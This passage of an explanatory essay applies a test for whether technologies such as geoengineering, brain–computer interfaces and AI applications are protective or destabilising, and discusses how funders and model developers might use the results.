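Geoengineering is deliberately changing the climate, for instance by cooling the planet. Bostrom has warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals act alone, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. A brain–computer interface connects a person's brain to a computer. It might help people keep up with very capable AI, or it might give a company or a government influence over what they think.

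People's views about which technologies are protective also change with what they fear. Nielsen notes that in 2002 Bostrom placed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would put it there now.

Supposing universal access makes the geoengineering case much easier to judge, because the two sides in the original dispute were imagining different users. If each of 190 governments could cool the planet cheaply, the one that wanted the most cooling would decide for everyone, and the others might suffer. Nielsen cites the climate scientist Alan Robock's concern that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. Geoengineering would therefore be destabilising if everyone had access to it, even if it might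 be protective under a single international agreement.

Brain–computer interfaces remain hard to judge because the danger comes from whoever controls the device, and giving everyone a device doesn't determine who controls it. An interface that sends its data to one company and one that the wearer controls completely are different applications. Nielsen suggests asking who owns the technology, how secure it is and whether there are open versions. An assessor who can't answer these questions should say so and leave the application unclassified, because forcing it into one of the two categories would be misleading.

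Nielsen finds many present-day technologies easy to classify, and regards fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as clearly protective. He is most doubtful about the long-term effects of new technologies, and admits that he has no satisfying conclusion about them. Specifying users and a purpose, as the test requires, reduces the ambiguity but can't remove a disagreement about values.

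He also argues that advice to build protective technology assumes that the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. The procedure doesn't address this criticism by itself, but an assessor can partly correct for the problem by considering ordinary measures too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. Similarly, a bank may stop more voice fraud by phoning customers back than by buying a detector.

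### Decisions the answer can inform

Funders can use the test most freely, because they choose between applications rather than whole models. But a good result isn't enough to justify a grant. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that companies may build a useful application anyway, and then extra money only brings it forward a little. That can still be worthwhile if the application arrives in time for a crisis, or if the early progress leads to further progress. Forethought suggests looking for applications that markets neglect. Monitoring for unknown pathogens is a good candidate, since few people will pay to detect an outbreak that may never happen.

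Funders should also ask whether their project would speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks automated negotiation tools would do so very little, while tools that automate research in one field might help automate research in other fields. People who consider faster AI progress dangerous should count that against the project, and it could outweigh the benefits of the application itself.

To decide how to release a model, a developer needs the test results for every important application of the model and should pay particular attention to the worst ones. These results can help the developer choose between publishing the weights, offering a filtered service and limiting some abilities to trusted users. The test doesn't show how soon a rival will release something similar, so the developer needs to estimate that separately.

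The criteria also help with choosing safeguards, because each weakness suggests a different one. If victims have to act to protect themselves, a company can make the protection automatic. If defenders are too slow, a government can pay for more of them or give them access earlier. If the damage is irreversible, spending money on preventing the first misuse will probably do more good than setting it aside for compensation. For protein design, that means improving checks on DNA orders before plain-language tools become much better.
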